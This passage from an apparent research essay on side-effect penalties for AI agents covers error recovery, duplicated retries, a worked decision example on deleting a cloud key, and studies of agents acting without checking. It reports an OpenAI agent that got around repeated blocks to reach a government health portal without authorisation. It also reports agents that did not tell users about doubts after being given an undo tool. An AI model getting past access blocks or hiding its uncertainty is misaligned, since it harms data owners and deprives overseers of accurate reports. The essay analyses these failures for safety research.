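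Without help, the best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered from 16% of the errors it faced. With repair guidance, it fully recovered from 27%. In two of the three test environments, the best recovery rate with guidance was only 54%, even on errors with a known fix. If an action leaves a fix that always works but the agent would complete it only 54% of the time, a penalty based on the best policy records no loss, while one based on this agent's own behaviour would record a loss of 0.46.

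Task scores miss much of this damage. In one environment, 40 of 84 runs that passed the task's own tests left the original error in place, including cases with a duplicate payment. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) explains that evaluators often cannot list unrequested side effects in advance, so its method checks the whole record of a run for them. The record consists of actions and screenshots, so the check can still miss effects that never appear on the screen.

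Sometimes an agent does not know whether its own action took effect. In Sah, Sah and colleagues' *UndoBench* (2026), a service carries out a request, such as charging a customer, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. When two small open models simply retried the request, they duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. Request identifiers eliminated duplicates on the three services that recognised them. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that checking the outcome before retrying significantly reduced duplicates in every setting tested. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Li in which frontier agents also repeated an action in 56–74% of cases where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice.

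### One tool call, step by step

In an invented example, an agent is cleaning up the access keys of a company's cloud account, which programs use as passwords. It can permanently delete one old key, disable it until somebody needs it again, or ask the account's owner about it.

The agent first lists the outside variables. A billing job may use the key once a month, a partner company's program may use it, or sensors in the field may have it built in. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose at most one of these is true.

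It then estimates the probabilities. Suppose one such key in nine serves a monthly job. A log of the company's own programs shows no use of the key in the last 20 days of a 30-day month. A monthly job would leave no entry in this log one time in three, so the probability of a billing job falls to

$$\frac{\tfrac19\times\tfrac13}{\tfrac19\times\tfrac13+\tfrac89}=\frac{1}{25}=0.04$$

The log does not cover the partner or the sensors. The agent can only guess at those probabilities, and it chooses 0.02 and 0.01.

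The next step is to compare each action with doing nothing. The losses below show how much less of its work each system could do over the month. Disabling the key does more harm to the partner than to the others, because the partner would miss orders it could not recover later.

| Outside variable | Probability | Loss from deleting | Loss from disabling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing job | 0.04 | 1 | 0.1 |
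| Partner's program | 0.02 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sensors | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Expected loss | | 0.07 | 0.015 |

Deleting the key earns 1 and disabling it earns 0.8. With $\beta=5$, deletion has a net value of 0.65 and disabling has 0.725, so the agent prefers disabling, the recoverable option.

Asking the owner subtracts 0.15 from the agent's score for delay and interruption. If the owner knows about all three systems, the agent can use the answer to delete the key when nothing uses it, disable it if the billing job or the sensors use it, and leave it alone if the partner's program does. Asking is then worth 0.795 and is the best choice. If the owner doesn't know about the partner's program, asking is worth only 0.715, and disabling the key is slightly better. The agent therefore needs to estimate what the owner knows as well as which systems use the key.

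Badly calibrated probabilities can change the agent's decision. If the agent halves all three probabilities, it expects 0.825 from deletion and deletes the key without asking anyone, although the true value is still 0.65.

Leaving out a variable is harder to correct. An agent that never considers the partner will ask the owner, hear that nothing in the company uses the key, and delete it. If the partner's program does depend on the key, the agent will not have learned this from its calculation or from the owner's answer.

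The last source of error is an effect that a rollback cannot undo. Asking a question is itself a tool call, and if the agent emails the partner, it may reveal something about the company's systems. Waghmare and Sufi put messages meant for outsiders in class R4 even if the sender can delete the stored copy. Kovalenko and Redchych likewise class sending an email as destructive because recipients will have read it, even though the mailbox only gains a message. A penalty that compares files and databases before and after would miss this effect. But if designers treat every message as irreversible, the agent will get the same penalty for a harmless question to a colleague as for a leak.

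### How well models notice what is hidden

Recent models respond well to signs that something is missing, but they act without checking when there is no sign. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents requests such as cancelling a named customer's flight, and varied what a search showed when two customers had that name. An agent should not cancel either flight before finding out which customer the user means. The table shows how often agents acted without finding out. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra.

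| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the second | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

Zhao and colleagues also prove that if an agent can't read anything that distinguishes one matching record from two, it will act before asking a question just as often in both cases. In a POMDP, the agent would have the same observations and therefore the same belief. Only a prior that second records are common could make it cautious, and it would then be equally cautious when there was only one record.

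The tool's design can solve this problem without any penalty. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postal code to a simulated shop. When the search returned that customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. With a search that also checked the street, agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did without the second customer, provided the user knew the street and gave it truthfully.

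When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a tool for undoing the action, agents that had previously held back became more willing to act. Of the 12 agents that acted after seeing a count of two, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs. A penalty that treats reversible actions as harmless would encourage the same behaviour, but an undo tool helps only if somebody learns of the mistake in time to use it.

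Training can improve how models handle irreversible actions. Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models in a simulated office where every tool is labeled with what it changes and whether its effect is permanent. A four-billion-parameter model's task success rate rose from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop with tools it had not seen. The habit of confirming destructive actions carried over only partly to the new tools.

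Some harms are harder to recognise because the agent has to combine facts that each look harmless alone. *SEAM* (2026) tests computer-use agents on such hazards, including allergies and drug interactions.

There is less evidence about whether models can assign accurate probabilities to hidden facts. Large models are fairly well calibrated on factual questions, but *Belief-State Engine* points out that the research showing this does not cover beliefs about a hidden environment over many steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that good calibration at each step does not guarantee it over a whole task. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes a more direct test, a variant of chess in which players can secretly change which piece is royal. On every turn, the model makes a move and gives probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece is.

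A model that estimates probabilities well may still not act on them. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that as the penalty for wrong answers rose, models did increasingly worse than they would have by following their stated confidence. This is a reason to calculate a reachability or attainable-utility penalty in a separate program instead of telling the model about the penalty and trusting it to be careful. The program would still need the model to list the possibilities, unless people or records supplied the list.

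### A breach that its owner learned of 84 days later

During an internal evaluation in June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It reached non-public material, including aggregate statistics and internal file names. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

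According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the agent first accessed the portal on June 18, and OpenAI became aware of this during a review in August. On September 10, the company emailed the agency that runs the portal, using a public mailbox that staff checked once a day. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay between discovering the access and notifying the agency to "validating and investigating the facts".

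The agency could not object, repair anything or report harm until it knew what had happened. A penalty learned from outsiders' complaints would have recorded no harm for 84 days, and the agent might have repeated the behaviour elsewhere in the meantime. No undo system could have made the agent's operator forget what the files contained.

But missing information does not fully explain the breach. The Australian prime minister said that the agent had met repeated blocks and got around them. The blocks were evidence that the portal's owner did not want it there, and an accurate belief would have reflected that. For that evidence to affect a penalty, the designers would have needed an auxiliary goal about other people's control over their own data. The agent's access did not make the portal's public statistics less available, so a goal of using them would have been no harder to achieve.

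Delay also weakens Overman and Bayati's guarantee. If reports of harm can arrive up to $D$ actions late, the delay adds $D/(t+1)$ to the bound on the average rate of harm after $t+1$ actions. For an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, a delay of 84 days is 84,000 actions, and this term would take about four and a half years to fall to 0.05.
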